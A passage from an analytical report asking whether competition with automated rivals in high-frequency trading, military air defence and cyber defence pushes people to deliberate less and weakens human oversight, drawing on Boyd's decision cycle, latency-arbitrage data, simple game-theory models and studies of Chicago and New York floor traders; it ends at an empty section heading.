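# Do people decide like machines when they compete with machines? Evidence from trading, war and cyber defence

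## The claim, and what deciding like a machine means

Many contests once fought only between people now involve machines. Trading firms compete with programs, air-defence crews face drones and missiles that need little human steering, and companies defend their networks against intruders who have automated much of the break-in. A recurring claim in writing on these fields is that, to keep up, people think for less time, follow rules they set in advance, and hand decisions to software or approve its output without reading it. According to this claim, human control weakens on every side as a result, although nobody chose that outcome.

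The time people have to decide varies greatly between contests. A trader in London who reacts to a share price move by hand is too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found that races between high-frequency traders, automated firms that profit from acting within thousandths or millionths of a second, most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A destroyer captain in the Red Sea has longer. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, commander of the US Fifth Fleet, told CBS that a Houthi missile takes about 75 seconds to arrive, and that the captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" of that to decide whether to shoot it down, as The Palestine Chronicle reported. A security analyst usually has time to read the whole alert. An intruder's breakout time is how long it takes them to get from the first compromised computer to others on the network. CrowdStrike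 (2026), a company that sells network defence, put the average for criminal intruders in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds.

The trader can take part in the race only through software. The captain can take part without it, given preparation, and the analyst usually can. The captain also faces a different sort of opponent, because people decide to launch the missile and only its flight is fast. Strictly, an automated adversary is a competitor whose relevant decisions are made wholly or mostly by software. Decision time, the interval between receiving information and committing to an action, can be short without such an adversary. Compression is the shortening of that interval, whether someone orders it or it happens gradually.

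### Boyd's cycle and the case for speed

Military writers usually discuss decision time using terms from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist. Boyd described a fight as a contest between two repeating cycles. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. Each action changes the situation, so both sides have to observe again.

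Speed gives an advantage because the slower side responds to a situation that has already changed. If one side completes its cycle in ten seconds and the other in thirty, the faster side has acted three times by the time the slower side acts on what it saw. Boyd (2018), in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of briefing slides from 1987, advised fighting at "a faster tempo or rhythm" than the opponent and, ideally, getting inside the opponent's cycle. He expected this to confuse opponents, who would overreact to some events and underreact to others because they could not form an accurate picture of what was happening. His aim was to compress one's own time and stretch the adversary's, and he cited jet combat over Korea and the German campaign of 1940 as examples.

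People understandably read this as a case for speed. Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010) reproduces a slide that reads, "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that war can be seen as an effort to shorten one's own cycle while slowing the enemy's, and that using AI to shorten the cycle is now at the forefront of the Army's science and technology work.

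Boyd himself thought rapidity included knowing when to slow down, as Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, explains in the introduction. According to Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, Boyd came to see "quickness" rather than raw speed as the important quality, since a side that understands how its opponent reads events can set a trap. An opponent who reacts instantly to a feint is worse off than one who hesitates.

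The full diagram of the cycle, which Air University's *Errata* to the book reprints, also shows orientation as made up of culture, inherited traits, previous experience, new information, and the work of taking ideas apart and recombining them. Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" lead from orientation straight to action, bypassing the decision step. A practised pilot acts on a situation without stopping to choose. A person can therefore become faster by learning more, as the pilot did, or by leaving steps out, but only leaving steps out is a problem for oversight.

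### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes how much control people have over a machine's actions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined these terms for weapons, and its definitions have since become standard. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, it acts without any human input.

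Whether someone is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on which process is being described. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop, watching, if the process is managing speed and distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using the terms, partly because they set no minimum quality for the human's involvement and partly because they leave out people whose work came earlier, such as the system's developers.

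The lack of a minimum standard for human involvement matters most for oversight. A captain who approves a shot after nine seconds is in the loop, but probably has less control than a supervisor who is only on the loop but has an hour, good information and a stop button. Human Rights Watch recognised this problem and classed weapons with very weak supervision as effectively out of the loop. It also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but thought an override worthless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". In this report, effective oversight means human review with enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. Nominal approval means a sign-off that satisfies a formal requirement but could not realistically have changed anything.

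The loop terms have faults, but they reflect a real shift in what officials say they want. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command that defends North America, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to decide "at the speed of relevance". DiNapoli quotes this testimony as well as Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who in 2024 no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

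### Four ways to behave like a machine

People who "decide like machines" might be doing any of four things, and each can happen without the others.

People competing with machines might simply decide faster. In July 1988 the captain of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that he mistook for an attacking aircraft. He decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first seeing the plane as a possible threat, according to the official report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He had not delegated the decision, and the investigators thought stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role in it.

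People who decide like machines might follow a rule that somebody fixed beforehand. On 26 September 1983, an early-warning system reported American missile launches to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts that the protocol treated such a warning as a real attack, to be answered with a nuclear counterstrike. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. A rule of this kind moves the decision to an earlier date, when the people writing it have time to think but cannot know the circumstances. A person still has to carry it out and can refuse.

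Delegation removes that person by giving software, or a fixed rule, authority to act without a fresh human decision. On American warships, the crew can switch on an air-defence mode in which the system detects incoming threats and shoots them down by itself. The crew may deliberate at length about whether to switch it on, so delegation can still involve slow and careful human judgement, but at a different point.

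The last possibility is approving a machine's output without examining it. Hawkins describes a shop cashier who told Hawkins's mother that a paperback cost over a thousand dollars. When she objected that this was absurd, the cashier shrugged and pointed at the monitor. The cashier was a human in the loop, with no rival and no need to hurry. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes as over-reliance on an automated system even when evidence contradicts it. Because the bias occurs without competition, finding it in a military targeting cell does not show that competition caused it.

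### The argument

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. In some contests the faster side gains at the slower side's expense.
2. Automation makes a rival faster than a deliberating person can be.
3. The slower side answers by cutting its own deliberation.
4. The cuts remove judgement as well as delay.
5. The rival answers in kind.

Therefore human oversight erodes on both sides, even if both would have preferred to keep it.

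Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made this argument in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He warned that militaries chasing faster reactions could cede effective control of war to machines, and said something similar had already happened in the stock market. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives the fullest version of the argument. It treats the problem as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. One state automates to react faster, its rivals feel exposed, and they automate too, "just to keep up". Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same feedback, in which AI speeds up war and faster war makes AI more necessary. They imagine military leaders who would rather every country automated less but do not trust their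 adversaries to hold back. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* applies the same reasoning to cyber defence, where an attacker's AI may turn a software flaw into a weapon in minutes while the defender's repair waits for a person to review it.

These arguments are mostly about what could happen, and their main precedent is the stock market. Each step can fail in a different way.

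Robert Work, as US Deputy Secretary of Defense, raised the strongest form of the idea that speed gives an advantage when he asked how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines decide faster, even if badly. The worry makes sense only where the advantage of speed outweighs the loss in decision quality. Contests in which slower, better decisions win just as often, or in which the order of moves hardly affects the result, would narrow the argument without refuting it, because its premise covers only "some contests". Even in those contests, oversight may not be safe, because an officer who believes the popular reading of Boyd will cut deliberation whether or not speed wins.

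Software can clearly outpace a thinking person in a race of ten microseconds, but its speed matters less where thinking is a small part of the delay. If an aircraft needs an hour to reach its target, deciding a minute faster gains little. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that logistics hold back physical warfare in a way they do not for cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. Scharre also noted that people still steered most of the tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine by remote control. The premise does not yet apply where people still make the rival's decisions.

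It is much less certain that the slower side responds by deliberating less. It could instead harden its defences, shift to a contest where speed matters less, or accept some losses. Scharre's interview offers considerable evidence that militaries are reluctant to hand decisions to machines. Senior American officers strongly prefer to keep humans in the loop, militaries tend to be conservative about such changes, and crews have seldom used the automated modes of air defences in combat, although these systems have existed since at least the 1980s. Scharre expects the shift to take decades. However, the Kroc Institute at Notre Dame notes that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a strategy to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force". Automation and faster decisions are also not always responses to a rival. An organisation may automate to save wages, and a field can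 speed up because slow competitors leave it, without any individual changing.

Judgement is the hardest part to measure. Removing a queue or a redundant signature saves time and loses nothing of value. But Hawkins thinks that as the cycle shortens, commanders have less time to grasp a machine's logic and feel pressed to decide on a poor understanding of it. Evidence that hurried reviewers catch as many errors as unhurried ones would weaken this view, as would evidence that the judgement had moved to the people who design and test a system and set its limits. DiNapoli says that talk of humans in the loop ignores this earlier involvement. Judgement exercised in advance, however, does not cover cases nobody foresaw. Scharre points out that an AI meant to recognise a surprise nuclear attack would have no real example to learn from, and Petrov's protocol made no allowance for a faulty warning.

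Finally, the rival has to respond specifically to the other side's speed. Two armies that buy similar software in the same year may be reacting to each other or to the same sales pitch. Scholars of arms races have long drawn this distinction. Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* adopts, requires abnormal growth in military spending on both sides that comes from the rivalry and not from domestic causes. Scharre concludes that military AI does not meet the spending requirement, at roughly 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget in 2020, but maintains that a race in speed could still happen. The chain would stop here if a rival saw its opponent speed up and kept its own pace, or if an outside authority could slow both. In stock markets, regulators responded to sudden crashes by introducing automatic trading halts that bind every firm. States have no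 regulator above them, so rivals in a war would have to create any comparable pause themselves.

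## When being faster wins

The best evidence that faster competitors gain at the expense of slower ones comes from stock exchanges, where the rules give the whole prize to whoever arrives first.

### How a stale price becomes a race

Most share trading now runs through an electronic order book, which lists standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Firms called market makers keep both kinds of offer in the book. One might offer to buy a share at £10.00 and sell it at £10.01. It earns the difference, called the spread, for letting others trade whenever they like.

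Suppose the same share also trades on a second exchange, and a burst of buying there lifts the price to £10.05. The offer to sell at £10.01 is now stale. The market maker wants to withdraw it, and every other fast firm wants to buy at £10.01 and resell at the new price. They all see the public price change at practically the same moment and send messages to the first exchange, which processes the messages for each share one at a time, in order of arrival. If the market maker's cancellation arrives first, the market maker avoids the loss. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gets the shares, and everyone who arrives later gets an error message.

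Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage, latency being the delay between an event and the response to it. Aquilina and colleagues describe it as an opportunity so mechanical and obvious that taking it is "primarily a contest in speed". The winner needs no secret information and no better opinion of the company. Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), blamed a "basic flaw" in the design of exchanges. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and owned identical machines, the exchange would still have to process one message before the others, and its sender would make money. (If exchanges pooled orders over a short interval and cleared them together, a microsecond's lead would be worth nothing.)

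Firms pay a great deal for small leads. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, a private company laid a $300 million fibre-optic cable in 2010 that cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and trading firms reportedly paid up to $300,000 a month to use it. An observer quoted by Budish and colleagues said that anybody trading in both cities "has to be on this line, or they're dead". Within a few years, microwave links had made the cable obsolete by cutting the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

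Some trading firms now compete over billionths of a second. Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* covers a dispute at Eurex, a German derivatives exchange. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, complained that some rivals sent streams of malformed data before news arrived, so that the start of their order was already on its way when the news came. Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested that this gained them up to 6.4 billionths of a second, in which light travels one or two metres, and made them four times as likely to be first. Eurex said the practice complied with its rules, but announced that its traffic limits would also count such data from April 2026.

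### Counting the losers

Ordinary market data record only the messages that change the order book. They include the winner's trade but not the attempts of firms that came too late, so a race looks like any other trade. Aquilina and colleagues avoided this problem because Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large British-listed companies. The data covered 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages, including the failed attempts.

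The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reaction to the first. They calculated the minimum time for a reaction by adding the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the fastest reaction they found in the data, 29 microseconds. They treated two messages as simultaneous if the gap between them was shorter than this total, which they capped at 500 microseconds.

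By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's most common lead was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. Races took up only 0.043 seconds of the trading day for each share but accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume. They were so close that in about 4 per cent of them the first message to reach the exchange lost, because of small random delays inside the exchange's system.

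A single race was worth about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner's trade was showing a loss one second later. These small gains added up because there were some 71,000 races a day across the index. The researchers estimated the annual total at about £60 million for British shares and extrapolated this to about $5 billion for shares worldwide. The global figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on the maximum time gap and minimum number of firms used to define a race. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile, they estimated $7 billion. The extrapolation ignores differences between countries' markets and leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

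The losers' results matter more for the first premise. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. Firms outside this group did only 20 per cent of the trading against stale offers, but they owned 58 per cent of the offers that the winners picked off. When somebody traded with one of their offers outside a race, these slower firms made an average of 0.15 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) after the price had settled. In races they lost an average of 1.93, which left them with an average loss of 0.30 overall. They tried to cancel their offers in under 8 per cent of the races that concerned them, compared with 35 per cent for the top six. The researchers' best guess is that by the time a slower firm knew its price was stale, it had already received notice of the trade, and that at half a price step per lost race it could accept the loss as a cost of doing business.

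The premise that being faster wins holds most strongly in these trading races, where the side with a tiny lead takes everything and the money comes from the slower side. But every serious contestant was already a program, and the decision involved hardly any judgement. A price of £10.01 is wrong once the market has moved to £10.05, and thinking for another minute would not change that. Because deliberation was worth very little in these races, they are a poor guide to contests over whether a blip on a radar screen is an airliner.

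### Newer measurements

Nobody seems to have replaced the worldwide estimate of $5 billion. *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026) still relies on that figure and its range. A new estimate is difficult mainly because researchers seldom get hold of failed messages. Without these messages, they can only look for indirect signs of racing.

*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found that about a quarter of order-book events followed the previous event too quickly to be a response to it, though it attributed many of these fast events to noise. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) studied more than a year of trading in a single futures contract on CME, the Chicago exchange, and found that the exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. The traffic looked like racing after trades,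 but Maciejewski left open why the orders arrive so close together.

Evidence on who profits is more direct where researchers can compare traders whose connections differ in speed. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) notes that in 2015 and 2016 American firms with direct data feeds saw price changes within tens of microseconds, while those relying on the shared public feed waited about 1,128 microseconds. It also cites a study of dark pools, which are private venues that take their prices from public exchanges. In that study, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of trades made at stale prices.

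The younger cryptocurrency markets seem to be developing the same way. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimated that 19 firms made $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades on price gaps between conventional crypto exchanges and those that run on a blockchain. Three of the firms took about three-quarters of that money. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examined arbitrage that takes two trades in quick succession. On Binance, a large crypto exchange, the usual delay between the two trades fell from 70–80 thousandths of a second to under 10, while the profit on each pair shrank. The paper suggests growing competition as the reason, which fits the London pattern, although the data do not include firms that tried and failed.

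### Two rivals and a prize

Firms keep paying for speed even though, as a group, they would be better off if they all stopped. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by investing in speed whatever its rivals do. A firm that stays slow loses money to a faster rival, but if both invest, both pay for the speed and competition removes the gains.

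Traders pay for cables and chips to be faster. In the contests that worry critics of military AI, the drawback of speed is mistakes, and a simple model shows when rivals would fall into the same trap. Two rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each decides in advance whether to deliberate or automate. If only one automates, it is faster and takes all of V. If they make the same choice, they are equally fast and each gets half of V on average. A rival that automates also loses e, the damage from errors that a deliberating person would have caught.

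Let V be 10 and e be 3. If both deliberate, each gets 5. If only one automates, it gets 10 − 3 = 7 and its rival gets nothing. If both automate, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. Two changes to these payoffs produce different games.

| Game | Both deliberate | One automates | Both automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (basic version) | 5 each | 7 and 0 | 2 each |
| Chicken (disaster costs each side 4 if both automate) | 5 each | 7 and 0 | −2 each |
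| Stag hunt (bonus of 3 each if both deliberate) | 8 each | 7 and 0 | 2 each |

In the basic version, automating is the better choice against both a deliberating rival (7 beats 5) and an automated one (2 beats 0). Both sides therefore automate, and each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. More generally, automating is better whenever e, the loss from errors, is less than half of V, the prize, whatever the rival does. Robert Work's worry about competitors whose machines decide faster but worse depends on this comparison. If the loss from errors is more than half the prize, the sensible response to a rival that automates is to keep deliberating.

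In a single prisoner's dilemma, each side would automate even if it were certain that the other would not, so good intentions and better information should not help much. Slowing everyone down equally should not help either, because the faster side still gets the reward. Results from a laboratory market in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) support this fairly well. When a delay applied to all traders, participants spent about as much on speed as before. When market makers could cancel without the delay, spending fell by 20 per cent. Across both designs, traders facing a delay still put 66 per cent of their money into speed.

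Rivals who meet repeatedly have more room to hold back, because each can punish the other later. Even then, the kind of game they are playing depends on the payoffs. *To snipe or not to snipe, that's the question!* (Kokabisaghi, Dorsman and Pauwels, 2019) models traders who can either snipe at every opportunity or hold back some of the time. The model became something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back was a form of cooperation that left all the traders better off, only when they were risk-averse enough.

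Suppose that two automated systems can set off a disaster, such as a market crash or an accidental war, that takes 4 from each side's payoff. If both sides automate, each then gets −2, so the best reply to an automated rival is to deliberate and accept 0. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In each of its two stable outcomes, one side automates and the other gives way. Each side therefore has a reason to automate first and visibly, so that the other has to give way. If neither knows what the other will do, there is also an equilibrium in which each automates half the time, and the disaster then happens one time in four.

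The game is chicken only if the disaster is bad enough. With these numbers, any loss below 2 leaves automation the better choice whatever the other side does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. The players also have to believe the disaster could happen. A general who thinks a runaway exchange between machines is impossible will act as if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, even if it is actually chicken.

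In the stag hunt there is no disaster, but both sides gain an extra 3 when both deliberate, perhaps because they avoid false alarms or can negotiate. The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Mutual deliberation gives each side 8, so a side that trusts its rival to deliberate has no reason to automate for 7. A side that expects its rival to automate still prefers 2 from automating to 0 from deliberating. Mutual deliberation and mutual automation are both stable, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Deliberating is better only if a side thinks the chance of its rival automating is below one in three. Two rivals who would both rather deliberate can thus end up automating just because they are moderately suspicious of each other, but reassurance works here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

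### Contests that do not give everything to the first

All three games assume that the faster side takes the whole prize. On exchanges this is true by rule, because a computer processes messages in the order they arrive. Few other contests have such a rule, which is the most serious objection to applying the trading evidence to war or network defence.

The model can account for this objection if the faster side gets a share s of the prize, between a half and all of it, and the slower side gets the rest. Automating is then worthwhile only if e is less than (s − ½) × V. With a prize of 10 and error costs of 3, the faster side has to get more than 80 per cent of the prize. At 70 per cent, a side that automates alone gets 4, less than the 5 it would get by deliberating. A side that deliberates against an automated rival gets 3, more than the 2 it would get by automating too. Each side therefore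 does better by deliberating, whatever the other does, even though speed still brings an advantage.

Many urgent decisions are also not races in this sense, because they only have to meet a deadline. For the destroyer captain in the Red Sea, a shot fired a few seconds before the last useful moment protects the ship about as well as one fired a few seconds earlier, so the captain may as well use the extra time to look again. Deadlines can still take the decision away from people if they become short enough, but this happens at a definite threshold, whereas in a race any lead, however small, gives the other side a reason to go faster still.

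Speed can be a handicap even in trading. In *Speed Traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) put 746 students at Wuhan University into small laboratory markets, some with only human traders and some with software agents. The agents used a simple published method that adjusts the asking or bidding price after each accepted or rejected offer. Fast agents acted about once a second and slow ones about every five seconds. Each market ran for eight rounds of two and a half minutes, and the researchers measured what share of the possible gains from trade each group captured.

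When each side of the market had three people and three fast agents, the agents earned slightly more, with 50 per cent of the gains against 49 for the humans. This partly reproduced a well-known 2001 result in which software beat people. The agents did better than humans as buyers but worse as sellers, and human buyers closed much of the gap over the rounds. Slow agents in the same setting did a little worse than people.

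The results changed when all the agents were on one side and all the people on the other, with fast agents keeping a smaller share of the gains than humans in the same role. Six fast agents buying from six people kept 17 per cent of the total gains, compared with 50 per cent for six human buyers. Six fast agents selling to people kept 14 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for human sellers. Even as the only seller, a fast agent kept 33 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a human and 86 per cent for the slow agent.

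Peng and colleagues attribute this largely to impatience. Fast sellers probably made low offers early, which other traders quickly accepted, while slower sellers held out for a better price. The researchers call the result a speed trap. It resembles Boyd's point that an opponent who reacts instantly is easy to exploit.

Quick reactions could be an advantage in the experiment. In the mixed markets, students who scored well on a reaction test did better against the agents, and fast agents did well as buyers because they could grab underpriced offers. Committing early in a negotiation hurt when waiting would have brought better terms. A better program could react in microseconds and still refuse to lower its price, so the problem is partly a crude strategy. "Fast" in this laboratory also meant one second, a pace at which people can still compete. The experiment counts against the general belief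 that the faster side wins, and it suggests looking for exceptions wherever two sides bargain and neither has to settle first, which is often true of crises between states but never of latency arbitrage.

### Fast steps in slow operations

Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that cyber conflict moves as quickly as people suppose, even though it happens on computers and so seems likely to repeat the trading pattern. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* separates single technical actions from the operations they belong to. Scanning a network or downloading malware already happens at machine speed, and AI will not make such steps much faster. Large neural networks are slow compared with ordinary software. But AI can speed up technical tasks that used to take people a long time, such as finding a flaw in a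 program, working out how someone else's code works, or writing a repair.

An operation also needs people to decide what to attack or protect, what side effects to accept and who has to agree. Lohn expects these decisions to stay slow for as long as people want control over the agents acting for them, whether human or machine. Even handing the decisions to a very capable machine might not remove the delay, because someone or something would still have to find out what the people affected want, and their aims differ and are often unstated. Attackers also have a reason to go slowly, because unusually fast activity can give them away.

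Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and they limit the first premise more than they contradict it. When attackers steal a company's data within minutes, it hardly helps the company that they spent weeks planning. The faster side does win that part of the contest, and breakout times measured in minutes describe the problem fairly. But speed is an advantage only at particular steps. A defender could let software disconnect an infected laptop at once and still give people an afternoon to decide whether to shut down a factory or accuse a foreign government. It would be a mistake to rush those decisions because disconnecting the laptop is urgent.

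### Delegating out of fear

Organisations may make that mistake out of fear. Lohn thinks the pace of operations and strategy depends mostly on "brazenness and willingness to delegate". An organisation that fears its adversary will gain by handing such decisions to AI may hand over its own, and Lohn thinks this fear could do more to spread AI into high-level decisions than any real improvement in what AI can do. If so, the argument about machines and oversight could hold with a much weaker first premise, namely that people believe the faster side wins.

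The reply is plausible, but in these games it needs a further assumption. Fear of a rival's automation has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side automates anyway. In chicken, fear discourages automation, because a side convinced that its rival will automate does better to hold back. Fear does push people towards delegation in the stag hunt, where it is enough to believe that the chance of the rival automating is just over one in three. It can also do so where speed brings little advantage, if people misjudge the stakes. A government that thinks the faster side takes everything, when it really takes 60 per cent, will act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

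The two kinds of fear call for different evidence. A government in a stag hunt needs to know what its rival is doing, so inspection or a credible promise could change its mind. Neither would help with a government that overrates speed, because it would see a rival's restraint as an opportunity. It needs evidence of how much speed is worth. An official who says that the other side is bound to automate could be in either position, or could be saying so to get funding.

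## Imitating a rival or being replaced by one

People once did all share trading, and software now does much of it. This shift doesn't by itself show that people start to decide like the machines they compete with, because the market would look the same today if most of those people had left and none had changed how they decide.

The argument's third premise is that the slower side responds to a faster rival by deliberating less. This is emulation, which means changing how one decides because a rival decides that way and seems likely to win by it. Under selection, slow competitors lose or leave, so the group gets faster even though none of its members speeds up. An organisation may also automate to save money, regardless of its rivals, or because a government, an owner or an exchange has ordered it to.

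### Why competitors become alike

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states alike. States have no government above them, so each has to protect itself, and how it fares depends on what the others do. Rivals therefore copy the military innovations of whichever country is ahead, until their weapons and even their strategies look much the same. Waltz borrowed this reasoning from economics, in which some firms do better than others, through skill or luck, and their competitors either emulate them or "fall by the wayside".

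Waltz had little need to separate emulation from selection, because the survivors end up alike either way, but the distinction matters when asking whether people themselves change. Waltz also noticed that states die far less often than firms. Selection should therefore explain more of the change in trading, where a slow firm can go bankrupt, and emulation should explain more of it in war, where a beaten army usually survives and can learn. This is another reason for caution in applying evidence from markets to soldiers.

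Sociologists have explained this similarity without assuming that the copied practice works. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) names three mechanisms that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive change comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. Mimetic change is a standard response to uncertainty, in which managers who do not know what works copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. Normative change comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from one employer to the next. Examples of mimetic change include a general automating because a respected foreign army has done so, with no evidence that it helped, and a government overrating speed and copying a rival's haste.

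Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, asked instead why some militaries fail to copy an innovation that plainly works. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that adoption depends on how much money and organisational change the innovation requires. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology has civilian uses that share the expense. The organisational change is how far a military has to alter its training, careers and habits, which is hardest for old organisations with a fixed idea of their main task. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both, and few navies ever ran them well. Suicide bombing costs little, yet some long-established armed groups, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it. A state that cannot adopt an innovation can ally with one that has, look for a way to counter it, or stay out of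 the contest.

Horowitz's account weakens the argument that competitive pressure leads to imitation. An army may fear a faster rival and still keep its old procedures because it cannot change them. In that case, its slowness would not be evidence that it valued deliberation.

### How to tell the causes apart

Three questions separate most cases.

| Cause | Did the same people change how they decide? | What did the change follow? | Does it happen where no rival has automated? |
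|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Yes | A rival's change | No |
| Selection | No, they lost or left | A rival's success | No |
| Cost-saving | Sometimes | A fall in the price of software, or a rise in wages | Yes |
| Command | Often | An order, with one date for everyone under it | Yes, wherever the order applies |

An organisation can imitate a rival without its people changing how they decide. If a bank dismisses its traders and buys software because a rival did, the bank has copied the rival, but no trader has learned to decide like a machine. Those trades are still made without human judgement, so oversight can erode even where people have not changed.

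Real cases also mix the causes. When a minister orders an army to automate because a neighbouring country has done so, the army is following an order that began as imitation. Timing can also mislead. If two firms buy the same program a month apart, the second may appear to have copied the first, but both may have been waiting for the price to fall.

### What happened to the floor traders

Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Traders in Chicago used to deal in them face to face in trading pits. Many were "locals", who traded with their own money and did by hand what automated market makers do now. Software took over gradually. MacKenzie (2015), a sociologist of finance, writes that in 2010 some people still entered orders on the Chicago exchange's electronic market with a keyboard and mouse, but most participants were algorithms.

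CME, the company that runs the exchange, announced in February 2015 that it would close most of its futures pits, and closed them in July. Some floor traders objected that the electronic system could not handle certain complicated trades. Gousgounis and Onur (2016), in *The Effect of Pit Closure on Futures Trading*, used confidential records from the American futures regulator to trace what happened to the locals, who traded mainly for themselves. The records identified each trader, so the researchers could pick out the locals from late 2014 and look for them again after the closure.

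Most locals disappeared from the data after July 2015, including 62 of the 72 in ten-year US Treasury futures, about three-quarters of those in corn and all ten in lumber. The few who stayed in the Treasury market had mostly been trading options, a related kind of contract whose pits remained open, and they continued to do so. The researchers found no evidence that pit traders moved to the electronic market and concluded that the traders' skills did not seem to transfer readily.

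By the "same people" test, this is selection, because the locals did not become faster. The pits lost business for years, and then CME closed them. By the time of the announcement they handled less than 5 per cent of corn trading, and their share of livestock trading had been falling from as much as 40 per cent. But the study probably overstates how rarely people adapted. A trader who joined an electronic firm might have received a new identification number and so would look like someone who had quit. The data also end in December 2015, which left less than six months for retraining. And anyone still in a pit in late 2014 had already had a decade of chances to leave, so the traders most willing to change had probably gone.

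An earlier study, Naomi Boyd and Alexander Kurov's *Trader Survival* (2012), followed floor traders in energy futures at NYMEX, a New York exchange, when electronic trading began alongside the floor. Most adapted, but more dropped out than before, and the survivors' profits fell dramatically. Traders who used both the floor and the screen seemed to have an advantage, as did those who traded in several energy markets.

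The New York traders are the better evidence that people changed, but they changed their tools more than how they decided. A person who reads prices from a screen and clicks still chooses each trade. The study also found that in the mixed market, scalpers, who hold a position only briefly, were more likely to fail than traders who held theirs for longer. Traders seem to have been safer in a business where speed mattered less. If acting more like a machine had been the way to survive, the quickest traders should have done best.

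Cost and convenience also explain part of the change. Pankaj Jain's 2005 study of the leading exchanges of 120 countries, which Gousgounis and Onur cite, found that automation made shares easier to trade and made it cheaper for listed companies to raise money. An exchange had reason to want those benefits even if no other exchange had automated, but exchanges also compete for listings, so the study doesn't cleanly separate these benefits from the pressure of competition. Newcomers also changed the mix of traders. Another study that Gousgounis and Onur describe found that trading by financial institutions rose sharply when NYMEX introduced electronic trading.

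Emulation is easy to find at the level of firms, among those that were already automated. The rush to pay for faster links between Chicago and New York meets every test for emulation: the same firms changed, they changed because their rivals had, and a lead of three milliseconds would have been worthless without rivals. But these firms imitated each other's cables and computers, and their staff did not start thinking at those speeds.

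### People and fast agents in one market

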